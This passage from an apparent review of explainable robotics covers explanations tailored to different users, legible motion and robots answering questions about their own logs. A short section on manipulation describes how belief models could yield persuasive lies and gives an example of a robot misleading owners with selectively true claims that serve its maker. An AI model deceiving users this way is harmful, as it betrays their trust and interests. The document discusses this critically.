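*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, points out that several explanations can tie for shortest and that users value them differently. A robot can avoid explaining by doing what the user expects. In the second study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the participant's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

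### One answer for two people

The owner and the grandparent each lack one fact about the cup, and the robot could handle this in several ways.

| Approach | What the robot says | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation for both | "The cup is full, and I don't move full cups." | Each person hears one fact they already knew |
| A separate explanation for each | To the owner: "The cup is full." To the grandparent: "I don't move full cups." | The robot has to know who is asking and what that person believes |
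| A question first | "Did you think the cup was empty?", followed by the missing fact | The conversation takes longer, and the person has to answer |

For a single cup, the shared explanation is clearly the best choice. It takes ten words, and asking a question first would only delay the answer. The case for tailoring gets stronger as people join the table. Suppose a teenager knows the rule and can see the drink, but thinks the robot could pour it away first. The shared explanation now needs a third fact, that the robot can't pour, and everyone hears two things they already knew. If ten people each lacked a different fact, each would already know nine tenths of the explanation, though it would not grow if they all lacked the same one.

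Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, demonstrated a single explanation for two people working with a robot, a teammate inside a damaged building and a commander outside. Both people wrongly thought one path was clear and another blocked. The teammate also wrongly thought a third path, leading to the robot's destination, was blocked. The program's explanation contained three corrections, but the commander needed only two of them.

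Their program combines the listeners' models into two, so it doesn't have to check each listener separately. In the optimistic model, actions are as easy as any listener believes, and in the pessimistic model, they are as hard as any listener believes. If the robot's plan works in the pessimistic model, it works for every listener. If no plan beats it in the optimistic model, no listener can think of a better one. The program adds corrections until the plan passes both tests.

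Separate explanations are shorter, but Sreedharan and colleagues warn that they may be inconsistent and cause confusion. The Fetch example shows how this could happen even when every statement is true. Suppose the robot tells one person that driving requires a tucked arm. A second person already knows that tucking lowers the torso, so the robot tells them only that driving requires a lowered torso. If the first person overhears, they will think the robot has forgotten a step. In a home, where people hear each other's conversations, a robot may have to give the longer monotonic explanation.

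### When the robot doesn't know what the user believes

All these calculations start from the user's model, which no one can observe directly. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn this model, but the rest of their paper assumed it already had one. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) still lists access to an approximate user model among its basic method's assumptions.

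One way to handle uncertainty about what a user believes is to treat her as a set of possible users with different beliefs. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati considered a robot that was unsure about four things: what its commander believed about each of two paths, whether she knew that the robot couldn't use its hands, and whether she knew that clearing rubble takes an arm. Each had two possibilities, so there were 2^4 = 16 possible user models. In general, k such unknowns give 2^k models.

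They define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the user models for which it works, so an explanation with a robustness of 1 works for all of them. In their example, that explanation had three statements, and the commander already knew one of them, that clearing rubble takes an arm. They note that telling people things they already know can annoy them and reduce their trust. Asking the commander a question first can remove some of the unneeded statements, since a clear answer about one of the four unknowns cuts the possible models from 16 to 8.

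The guarantee covers only the possibilities the robot has considered. If it never considers that the owner might think the cup is empty, it may just repeat the owner's own rule. The owner might still infer that the robot thinks the cup is full, since the rule is about full cups. A more serious error occurs when the robot is wrong. If its camera mistakes an empty cup for a full one, even a perfectly calculated correction will replace the owner's true belief with a false one.

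Another approach starts from the user's question. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook on this line of research, describes a program that assumes the user lacks certain facts or, in the extreme case, knows nothing about the task and thinks any plan would work. When the user asks why the robot did one thing instead of another, the program looks for the smallest set of facts that rules out the alternative. For someone who knows nothing about the cup, that set includes both the drink and the rule.

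This gives the same ten-word sentence as the shared explanation, which weakens the claim that no single text can serve everyone. An answer written for someone who knows nothing will often serve everyone else too, although it will be longer than most of them need. It may still fail people with false beliefs. The textbook says they may need further explanation of why the robot's own plan works, and suggests letting them ask about the steps they doubt.

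A robot can also choose its explanations without an explicit user model. The method in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) learns from people's feedback which messages help them make sense of a robot's actions, then picks the messages that should work with the least communication. But this learning happens before the robot meets its user, so the result depends on whether that user resembles the people who gave the feedback.

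### Two recent systems

Language models have made it much easier to estimate what a user believes from ordinary speech. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, used one on a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user asks, for example, why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". The language model picks out the object and the action, then searches the robot's records for the likely misunderstanding:

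1. If the robot's database has no such kind of object, the robot says that it doesn't know the object.
2. If the action is available after all, the robot says so.
3. If the robot knows this kind of object but hasn't located one in the room, it says that it can't see one.
4. If an unmet condition blocks the action, the robot names the condition. Otherwise it says that it hasn't learned the action.

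The user can then correct the robot. If the robot says the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system changes its record and tries again. This fixes the camera's error, which earlier versions of model reconciliation could only explain. But a user who is wrong about the microwave can put a false entry into the robot's records.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 episodes, running each three times. It was correct every time when the problem was an object the robot hadn't located, 79% of the time when the problem was an unmet condition, and 78% of the time when suggesting how to move the wheelchair for a better view. Some errors came from names in the robot's records. One kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy on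 unmet conditions to 92%. A language model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse.

One of the researchers and the same language model that ran the system scored the answers, and their scores agreed closely. No users took part, so these figures measure whether the answers matched the expected ones, not whether anyone understood them. The system also needs readable records of objects and actions, which a modular robot has but a VLA may lack. It tailors its answer to the question, not the person, so the owner and the grandparent will get the same reply if they both ask why the robot can't take the cup.

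In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) gave each user a separate record. After every explanation, a language model lists what the user has presumably learned, such as that the robot can't reach every object on the table. When the user asks another question, the system looks for related entries, estimates how likely the user is to remember them and shortens the new explanation accordingly. The estimate follows a standard forgetting curve, in which the chance of remembering falls exponentially with time.

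One study tested several designs for a kitchen assistant and a hospital patrol robot with simulated users. The best design wrote a full explanation, used it to search the user's record, and shortened the explanation only if the search found something relevant. The table shows how much shorter the explanations were than those for a user with an empty record.

| Topic of the new question | One week later | One month later |
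|---|---|---|
| Already explained to this user | 39% shorter | 26% shorter |
| New to this user | 2.5% shorter | 4% shorter |

The full explanations averaged 509 characters, so a 39% cut removes about 200 characters, or a couple of sentences. The small cuts to explanations of new topics matter just as much. A simpler design that gave the language model the user's whole record shortened familiar explanations by 66% after a week, but it also shortened unfamiliar ones by 65%, so users would have missed information they had never heard.

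This is good evidence that a robot can sensibly control the length of its explanations, but it doesn't yet show that people understand the shorter ones. Gebellí and colleagues plan to test that in a longer-term study. Their system treats whatever a user has heard as understood, so an owner who didn't follow the first explanation would get an even shorter one the next time.

### Groups first, then individuals

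The differences between users discussed so far have all been in what they know. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, argue that differences in ability, culture and emotional state matter too. A diagram is useless to someone who can't see it, and a child or a person with a language disorder may be unable to follow a long spoken explanation. A gesture that is clear in one culture may be ambiguous in another. Doğan and colleagues think this problem has become more urgent because many social robots now run on large language models, which produce fluent explanations but tend to give everyone the same generic one.

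One proposal is for robots to adapt first to broad groups, defined for example by age, accessibility needs or cultural background, and then to individuals as data accumulate. It doesn't involve a separate system for every user, because a robot that moves between many classrooms, or has occasional short check-ins with a patient, would never collect enough data about one person and may lack the computing power to retrain a model for each. Users would also help decide what the robot adapts and how it tells them about the changes. Developers would prefer small, carefully chosen datasets that include under-represented people to very large ones.

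Halilovic and Krivic (2024), in *Robot Explanation Identity*, propose that a robot estimate each user's preferences about what to explain, when, through which channel and at what length. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *Personalising Explanations and Explaining Personalisation*, suggest tailoring explanations to the user's role. A patient might hear that the robot saw them exercising, while a programmer could look at the individual body points it detected.

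None of these three papers reports an experiment, so they are best read as proposals. The argument about access is still very strong, because no experiment is needed to show that a blind user can't read a screen. Adapting to roles is also fairly safe, since a technician's job determines much of what they need to know. Defaults based on age or culture are more doubtful, because any average differences between such groups are a poor guide to what an individual user believes about a particular object.

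### Stereotypes and personal data

Doğan and colleagues themselves strongly criticise careless adaptation. They describe a robot whose language model has learned mostly from the behaviour of people who aren't autistic. It might mistake an autistic user's gaze or tone of voice for distress, back away and say, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." The considerate wording makes the wrong guess harder for the user to challenge.

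The system that keeps a record for each user shows how easily a stereotype can become a technical setting. Gebellí and colleagues suggest adjusting the forgetting rate to the type of user, such as young or elderly adults. If a maker set it higher for older people, the robot would repeat itself to every older user, including those with excellent memories. The obvious remedy is to treat the group setting as a first guess that the user can change. This takes little effort, but it only works if users know the setting exists.

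Adapting to individuals avoids some stereotyping but requires more personal data, because a robot has to recognise each person to keep a record of what they know. Gebellí and colleagues assume that a separate system recognises people and protects their privacy. In a home, that system would also have to handle visitors, who may never have agreed to let the robot recognise them. If it confused two people, a grandparent might get a shortened explanation meant for the owner.

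Where user data are processed also matters. Gebellí and colleagues sent their prompts to OpenAI's online service. This was harmless with invented users, but a product built the same way would send a company notes on what each member of a household knows. Besch and colleagues ran their language model on a workstation next to the robot, which keeps the data local but required two professional graphics cards. A shared explanation avoids the problem because the robot needs no records of its listeners. For many household questions, giving everyone a slightly longer explanation than they need seems better than keeping records on every guest.

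Explanations can also reveal personal data. If a visitor asks why the robot is bringing tablets to the bedroom, the true answer may be that someone there is ill. Love and colleagues suggest restricting explanations that involve protected information to certain users, so a robot should sometimes give some people a less complete answer.

### Manipulation and hidden adaptation

A robot that has a model of a person's beliefs can also work out what would persuade them. Chakraborti and colleagues recognised this in 2017. Their method produces honest explanations only because every correction to the person's beliefs has to match the robot's own model. Without that requirement, the same search would find the smallest set of lies that makes the plan look best. Chakraborti and Kambhampati later studied this problem formally as a question of persuasion in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*

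Even with the requirement, a robot can mislead people with true statements. Suppose a home robot orders its maker's detergent. It tells a thrifty owner that the detergent is cheap and an environmentally minded one that it is biodegradable. Both claims are true, but neither owner hears that the maker profits from the order. A minimally complete explanation allows this omission because it needs only enough information to make the plan look best. A monotonic explanation offers more protection because it must include any fact in the robot's model whose later discovery would change the user's mind. But it will still omit the maker's profit if that isn't in the model.

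Tailored explanations can mislead people unintentionally. Doğan and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation aimed at a particular user may make a robot seem more capable than it is. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) favour tailoring in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* but share this concern, arguing that a robot with good social skills and poor transparency can produce blind trust.

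These problems are harder to notice when the adaptation is hidden. The two detergent buyers would have to talk to each other to discover that they had heard different reasons. A safety assessor would also have trouble, since an explanation that passes a test with one user may not be the one the next user gets.

Love and colleagues propose that robots explain their own personalisation. If a robot suggests exercising now, the user could ask why, and the robot could answer that it thinks they prefer mornings and that it would otherwise have suggested the evening. The user could then ask why it thinks that, and it might answer that they seem happier when they exercise in the morning. Such explanations would let people correct a wrong guess, but as of 2024 Love and colleagues had found no system that provided them in human-robot interaction.

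The best design by Gebellí and colleagues allows a simpler, partial remedy. It generates the full explanation before shortening it, so a maker could save the full version for any user or assessor who asks. The robot could also say what it left out, for instance that it skipped the rule about full cups because it explained that rule last week.

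## The case for readable movement and shared signals

Supporters of readable movement point out that most people near a robot will never ask it a question. The visiting grandparent with a hand near the cup has perhaps a second to work out where the arm is going. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot may not even know whether it can answer. So the robot's movement, lights and sounds have to make its behaviour clear on their own. Readable movement would also avoid some of the difficulty of fitting explanations to each user, since a robot can reach for a cup in an obvious way without a record of a guest's beliefs.

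### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes mathematically between predictable movement, which people expect once they know the goal, and legible movement, which reveals the goal early. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable movement to the habitual handwriting people use in a diary, and legible movement to the more careful handwriting they use when someone else has to read it.

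In their model, the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the observer thinks costlier paths are exponentially less likely. Suppose the observer has watched the robot's hand move from its start S to its current position Q. The probability that the hand is heading for goal G is then approximately

P(G | S→Q) = P(G) × exp(−r × [C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) / Z

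- P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far.
- V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of getting there from the start.
- r is the rationality factor, which is how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If r is 0, the movement doesn't change the observer's mind at all.
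- Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1, and exp(x) means e to the power x.

The expression in square brackets is the size of the detour the robot would be making if G were its goal. An observer who sees the hand move away from the plate stops believing that the plate is the goal, because the path would be a poor way to reach it.

Dragan and Srinivasa leave out r, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses 1/r in a similar formula as a measure of inattention, so a person looking at a phone has a low r.

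The legibility score of a whole movement is

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here G* is the robot's actual goal, ξ(t) is the hand's position at time t, and both integrals run over the whole movement. The score is the average probability that the observer gives to the right goal, weighted by f(t) so that earlier moments count for more. A common choice for f(t) is T − t, where T is the total duration.

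### A calculation with two cups

Suppose a blue cup and a white cup stand close together on the table. The robot is reaching for the blue one, and the grandparent wants to pick up the other. Both cups cost the same to reach from the start, and the grandparent has no prior reason to expect either. The cost of the movement so far is the same for both cups, so it cancels out, and the formula reduces to

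P(blue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r × d))

where d is the remaining cost to the white cup minus the remaining cost to the blue one. The table uses invented costs and a rationality factor of 10.

| Path and observer | Remaining cost, blue | Remaining cost, white | d | P(blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, grandparent | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Bent path, grandparent | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
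| Bent path, second observer at another angle | – | – | −0.10 | 0.27 |

On the direct path, the grandparent can do little better than guess. The bent path leaves the hand slightly further from the blue cup than the direct path does, but much further from the white one. Only the difference between the cups affects the guess. If the grandparent is distracted and r falls to 1, the same bend raises the probability to only 0.57.

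The second observer sits where depth is hard to judge, and from there the hand seems closer to the white cup. This person will probably reach for the blue cup, just as the robot does. If the direct path would have given both people a probability of 0.62, the bent path leaves their average almost unchanged at 0.61, even though it makes the movement much clearer to one of them and misleads the other.

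### How far to exaggerate

Experiments support the model, but the effects are small. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people online videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored more for earlier correct answers and zero for wrong ones. The average score was 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

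Other participants imagined how the hand would move and then rated how well the video matched. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This disagreement is a serious problem for the method, because a robot can only calculate a legible path if it knows what its observer considers efficient.

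Exaggerating a movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In the model, the robot can keep raising its score by swinging ever wider. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with the dot by limiting the cost of its path and gradually raising the limit from 10 to 320. People's scores improved up to a limit of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the widest swing were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

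The surroundings also limit how much a robot can exaggerate its movements. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a bend to either side would suggest one of the other objects. In one simulated scene, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. In a kitchen, that obstacle could be someone's arm, so keeping a minimum distance from people should take priority over legibility.

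### Showing which side the robot will pass

People who meet a robot in a corridor need to know which side it will pass on, and they rarely care about its destination. Goyal and colleagues tested this difference with 45 people, who walked up and down a short laboratory hallway while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot. The table gives the average competence rating for each version and two measures the researchers later calculated from the recorded paths. "Time in hand" is how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were both on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart.

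| How the robot moved | Competence, 1 to 9 | Time in hand | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced the passing side that was emerging | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Chose the side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Showed a side picked at random and kept to it | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Only avoided collisions | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Showed its destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

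Readable movement depends on choosing the right information to reveal. The robot that showed its destination did worst, although it followed the standard method for legible movement. A straight path down a corridor shows most clearly which end the robot is heading for, so the method made the robot drive straight at people.

The version that picked a side at random is the most informative comparison. It often chose against the side that people in the study tended to use, yet it left them much more time than the versions that showed no side. This suggests that showing a side early is useful in itself, even when it isn't the side people usually take. But the three versions that showed a side also did more of the avoiding, so people may partly have liked that the robot got out of their way. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading,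 the answers did not differ significantly between versions.

A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They rated the three robot versions they met about equally, but the two that adapted their passing side left people more time (2.35 and 1.78 seconds) than the one that only avoided collisions (0.81 seconds).

The two-cup formula implies that distraction should weaken the effect of legible movement, but Goyal and colleagues found no sign that it did. They suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. Another possibility is that moving aside early helps people even if they infer nothing from it. Either way, the benefit seems to depend less on conscious inference than the theory assumes. The robot moved at only 0.33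 metres per second, less than a third of the undistracted participants' walking speed, which gave participants more time to react than a faster robot would have.

### Several observers and crowded tables

A home or restaurant usually has more than one observer, and they don't all see the same things. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni planned paths for robot waiters that would reveal the robot's goal while staying in one customer's view. They tested the paths with 300 people online, using videos filmed from a customer's seat. A path planned for one customer helped that customer but could be less clear to the others.

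Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, calculated how legible a robot's path is to an observer who sees only part of a room. In one simulated scene, the path that was best for an all-seeing observer went out of the real observer's view and scored 0.333 for legibility. A straight line scored 0.440, and a path planned around what the observer could see scored only slightly better, at 0.452.

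When several people are watching, a robot can plan its movement for the whole group. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021) proposed a model for finding the movement that works best for all the observers together. In an earlier study, Faria, Silva and colleagues (2017) had a robot serve water to three people and switch between predictable and legible movement to suit the situation. Switching worked better than always using either kind when all three people asked for water at once. Planning for the group still leaves a choice about fairness, because a movement that works well on average can badly mislead one person. When a robot arm moves among people's hands, it would be safer to plan for whoever has the worst view.

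Clutter makes the goal harder to guess even for one observer with a good view. A bend that gives the blue cup a probability of 0.95 against one rival gives it only 0.51 against 19, if each rival has the white cup's remaining cost. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, found a similar problem with real robots. Forty people watched robot arms reach for objects and guessed the target when the researchers paused each movement partway. Their guesses were significantly worse with 20 objects bunched together than with five in a row.

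The experiment also compared two methods of planning legible movement. They did about equally well with five objects, but one was clearly better with 20. An engineer who tested them only with five objects would have had no reason to choose the better method. Most dinner tables have more than five things on them, so makers should test legible movement in clutter before relying on it.

### Robots that learned to move by imitation

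Many newer robots learn their movements from demonstrations instead of calculating them from a mathematical objective. One common type of model, the diffusion policy, starts with random movements and refines them step by step into movements like those in its training examples. If the people who recorded the examples reached efficiently, the robot will tend to do the same, even where an efficient reach makes its goal ambiguous. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary diffusion policy scored lower for legibility in simulated reaching tasks than models built to produce legible movement.

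Makers may be able to make a robot's movement more legible without retraining the whole robot. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) left a trained policy of about 70 million parameters unchanged and added small networks totalling about 2 million. They trained one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and another on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style only when a simple geometric check detects another object in the region where it could cause confusion.

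In ambiguous reaching tasks, the add-on raised a measure of distance from the wrong object from 0.52 to 0.70, while efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Where the goal was already clear, efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80. This is a sensible compromise, because exaggeration is unnecessary when the reach is obvious, and an owner who has just asked for the blue cup already knows the goal. But these scores come from formulas, and neither Shi and colleagues nor Jacquet Crétides and colleagues tested whether people understood the movements any better.

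Both methods also need the robot's goal as an input, which a modular robot can supply from its plan. But a vision-language-action model (VLA) given the instruction "clear the table" may never specify which cup it is about to take, so an add-on would first need a way to identify it.

### Lights, sounds and displays

Signals can show some things that movement cannot. For example, a light could show that a stationary robot is about to start moving. But the meaning of a flashing blue light is a convention that people have to be taught, whereas they can interpret a reaching arm without lessons. In the hallway studies, a gong sounded when the robot was ready to set off, and participants understood it because the researchers had told them what it meant.

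Nobody gives pedestrians such a briefing. If every maker chooses its own colours and sounds, someone who has learned one company's signals may misread another's. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* points out that designers have no common reference and have to work out their own methods for each robot. The lights and sounds of nextVac, the fictional hospital cleaning robot, can meet the IEEE 7001 requirement, but a patient who stays for two days has little time to learn them. Shared signals would help if the patient had already come across them at home or in a shop.

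The argument for common signals is strongest for delivery robots and driverless vehicles, because pedestrians meet them unprepared, have seconds to decide, and can't make eye contact with a driver. In the hallway studies, Goyal and colleagues varied only the robot's movement and had it meet one person at a time, so the results don't show how many pedestrians would understand a light or display on one of these machines. To find out, researchers would have to show the signal in traffic to people who have had no instruction and ask what they think the vehicle will do next. They should count confident wrong answers separately, because a pedestrian who takes "I am about to move" for "you may cross" is in more danger than one who doesn't notice the signal.

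Such a test should also include several people at once. If a vehicle displays "go ahead" to one pedestrian, a cyclist on the other side may think the message is meant for them. A signal about the vehicle itself, such as "stopping" or "about to move", is safer because it is true for everyone who sees it.

For humanoid robots, a working group has started on common terms and technical specifications. A survey form for experts, HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, lists seven kinds of behaviour that the group wants to cover:

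- distance from people
- touch
- gaze
- pointing
- gesture, posture and facial expression
- voice and other sounds
- timing

The list consists mostly of behaviour that people already interpret in each other, and it doesn't mention lights or screens. This could make a humanoid's signals easier to learn than a colour code. But people will also interpret behaviour that the designers didn't intend as a signal. If a humanoid turns its head towards the grandparent only to point a camera, the grandparent may conclude that it has noticed their hand and will wait. A useful standard would therefore have to specify what a robot must be doing when it appears to look at someone, as well as how it should look at them.

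The form collects information from experts, including whether they agree with the existing definition of a humanoid, so the work it describes is at an early stage. The group will also have to use few signals. People may need to know that a robot is a machine, that it is recording or that someone is controlling it remotely, but each extra light or sound makes the others harder to remember.

### Movement rarely shows why

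Legible movement can show that the robot is reaching for the blue cup, but not that it is following a rule about full cups. Supporters can fairly reply that a bystander mostly needs to know what the robot will do next. The grandparent can move their hand out of the way without knowing the robot's reasons, and a clear reach towards the wrong cup gives the owner time to stop the robot.

A robot's movement can sometimes reveal part of the reason for it. In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control an arm together, and the robot has to guess what the person wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes movement that makes this guess visible. The arm's direction shows which object the robot has guessed, and the amount of control the robot takes shows how confident it is. A user who sees the arm drift towards the wrong cup learns that the robot has misunderstood, which is a large part of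 why the arm is moving that way.

Movement can show a robot's reason when that reason is a belief about a goal, because an arm can point to the goal. It can't show that the reason is a rule, a faulty camera or a missing skill, since none of these corresponds to a direction in space. Lights and sounds could indicate a few common reasons, such as a low battery or a blocked path, but designers would have to choose those reasons in advance. If the robot finishes clearing the table and leaves one full cup, the owner has no movement to interpret and can only ask why.

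## The case for robots that answer questions about themselves

An owner who can ask a robot why it didn't clear a cup can also ask whether it cleared everything else, or what it would do with a glass of wine. Designers used to have to anticipate each question and prepare a button or a fixed phrase for it. Large language models can match almost any wording to the information a robot holds, so people can now ask in their own words. Supporters of this approach argue that users know best what information they lack, so designers don't have to guess. It also reduces the need for user profiles, because a question reveals some of what the person doesn't know.

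A language model can interpret a question that nobody foresaw, but it can only answer truthfully if the robot recorded the relevant facts. Without them, it may well make up a plausible answer. Designers therefore still have to predict what people will want to know, at least well enough to decide what to record in the execution log.

### What people want to ask a household robot

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people recruited online what questions they would want a robot to answer. The 22 scenarios included 15 videos, averaging 35 seconds, of robots doing jobs such as cooking, tidying and folding clothes. The other seven were written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Each participant saw four or five videos and two texts, wrote down questions for the robot, and rated how important each question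 was.

The researchers removed 144 entries, mostly commands such as "Could you clean the fridge?", and sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

| What the question is about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| What it can do | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well it did | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
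| Why it did something | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| The state of the home | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Beliefs, opinions and feelings | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
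| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| What happens next | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| How it works | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

Research on explainable robots has concentrated on why-questions, which made up less than a tenth of all the questions asked. The share is low partly because questions about how the robot knew or decided something were counted separately, though they also ask for reasons. Together the three categories account for 21.6% of the questions, about the same share as questions about the details of what the robot did. One person sorted the questions, and a second person who re-sorted a sample of 96 agreed on 79% of them.

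How often people asked a question was a poor guide to how much they cared about the answer. Questions about possible problems ranked ninth in frequency but first in importance, with an average rating of 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions averaged 3.58, second from the bottom, and questions about beliefs and feelings came last at 3.53. A robot prepared only for the most common questions would be good at reporting what it did but unable to tell its owner what it does when something goes wrong.

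Questions about possible problems are also harder to answer. They resemble the "what would you do if…?" function at level 4 of the IEEE 7001 scale for users. A log records what happened, so it can't show what the robot would do if it dropped a glass for the first time. To answer such a question, the robot needs a way to predict its own behaviour, or results from tests in which it dropped a glass.

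The low rating of why-questions may not apply to a robot that has just done something odd. The videos mostly showed robots succeeding, and only a few of the written reports included a failure, such as a broken plate. An owner surprised by a leftover cup might rate a why-question much higher. Wachowiak and colleagues want to add videos of robots making mistakes. Participants also rated only the questions they had written themselves, so no participant compared all 12 categories.

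The way people learned about the task changed what they asked. After reading a report, 36% of their questions were about details of what the robot did, compared with 16% after watching a video, which already showed many of those details. Like the readers, an owner who comes home to a cleared table has not seen the robot at work. In some of the original footage for the videos, a person was teleoperating the robot, so a truthful answer to "How did you decide?" would be that a human decided. The researchers may have cropped the operator out of the picture.

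Novices and experienced users also asked different questions. The 76 people who rated their experience with robots as low devoted 23.3% of their questions to details of what the robot did and 9.8% to the state of the home. Among the 24 with more experience, the shares were 15.7% and 3.1%. The experienced group devoted a larger share to possible problems (by 4.6 percentage points) and to how the robot made decisions (by 3.5 points). A good log could answer most of what the novices asked. The two groups were different people, each seeing a robot do a task once, so the comparison doesn't show whether owners move on to harder questions as they get used to a robot.

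### From the question to the answer

Suppose the owner asks, "Why is that cup still there?" A typical system produces its answer in four steps:

1. It receives the question, usually as text from speech recognition.
2. It finds the part of the execution log that bears on the question, such as the list of objects and the plan from after dinner.
3. A specialised program or a general language model looks for the cause in those records. Here, a rule against moving full cups kept the cup out of the plan.
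4. A language model or a fixed template turns the cause into a sentence.

*Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), by the same four researchers as the question dataset, tested the second step with 180 questions about six robot plans. Each method could score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it found every relevant step of the plan and nothing else. A language model scored 0.91. A method that needs less computation and compares the meanings of sentences numerically scored 0.62. One that relied on keywords and grammar scored 0.02, so it would have been almost useless for questions in people's own words. In a preliminary study, 30 participants seemed to prefer the language model's combined explanations to raw logs. These results are encouraging, but a system can find the right records and still draw a false conclusion from them.

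A system that answers without checking the robot's records can sound just as convincing. In *Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules*, Bustamante, Knauer and colleagues give the example of EDAN, a wheelchair with a robot arm. A microwave is in view of the camera, but EDAN's object-finding program has missed it. If the user asks whether EDAN can locate the microwave, a model given only the camera image will say yes. The researchers' system, RACCOON, retrieves the program's list of objects, finds no microwave on it and says no, so the user knows why EDAN won't open the microwave.

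On 63 questions of this kind, RACCOON answered truthfully 92.1% of the time, compared with 31.7% for a camera-only model. An answer counted as truthful if it matched the robot's own records, even if those records were wrong about the room. This is the right test for an explanation, because the robot acted on its records. The researchers acknowledge that having one of them judge the answers may have biased the result.

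How a robot keeps its records also matters. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) tested how well a language model chose which room to look in, using 2,480 questions per method across ten households. The model chose the right room first 85.2% of the time when given the full history of sightings, compared with 77.0% and 76.0% for two methods that relied on written summaries. Adding notes to the full history made no measurable difference. A maker who keeps only summaries to save space may therefore discard details needed to answer later questions.

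### HEXAR and the undelivered coffee

A robot can keep a full log without having a language model read all of it for every question. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) compared reading everything with choosing one specialised explainer per question. The test robot was a TIAGo home assistant with five modules, each with its own explainer.

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the user's instruction, the plan and the status of each step |
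| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation log, with repetitive entries removed, and examples of common faults |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model works out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed |
| Speech | A fixed message reports that the robot ran out of time before it finished speaking |
| Pizza recommendation | A standard statistical method ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice |

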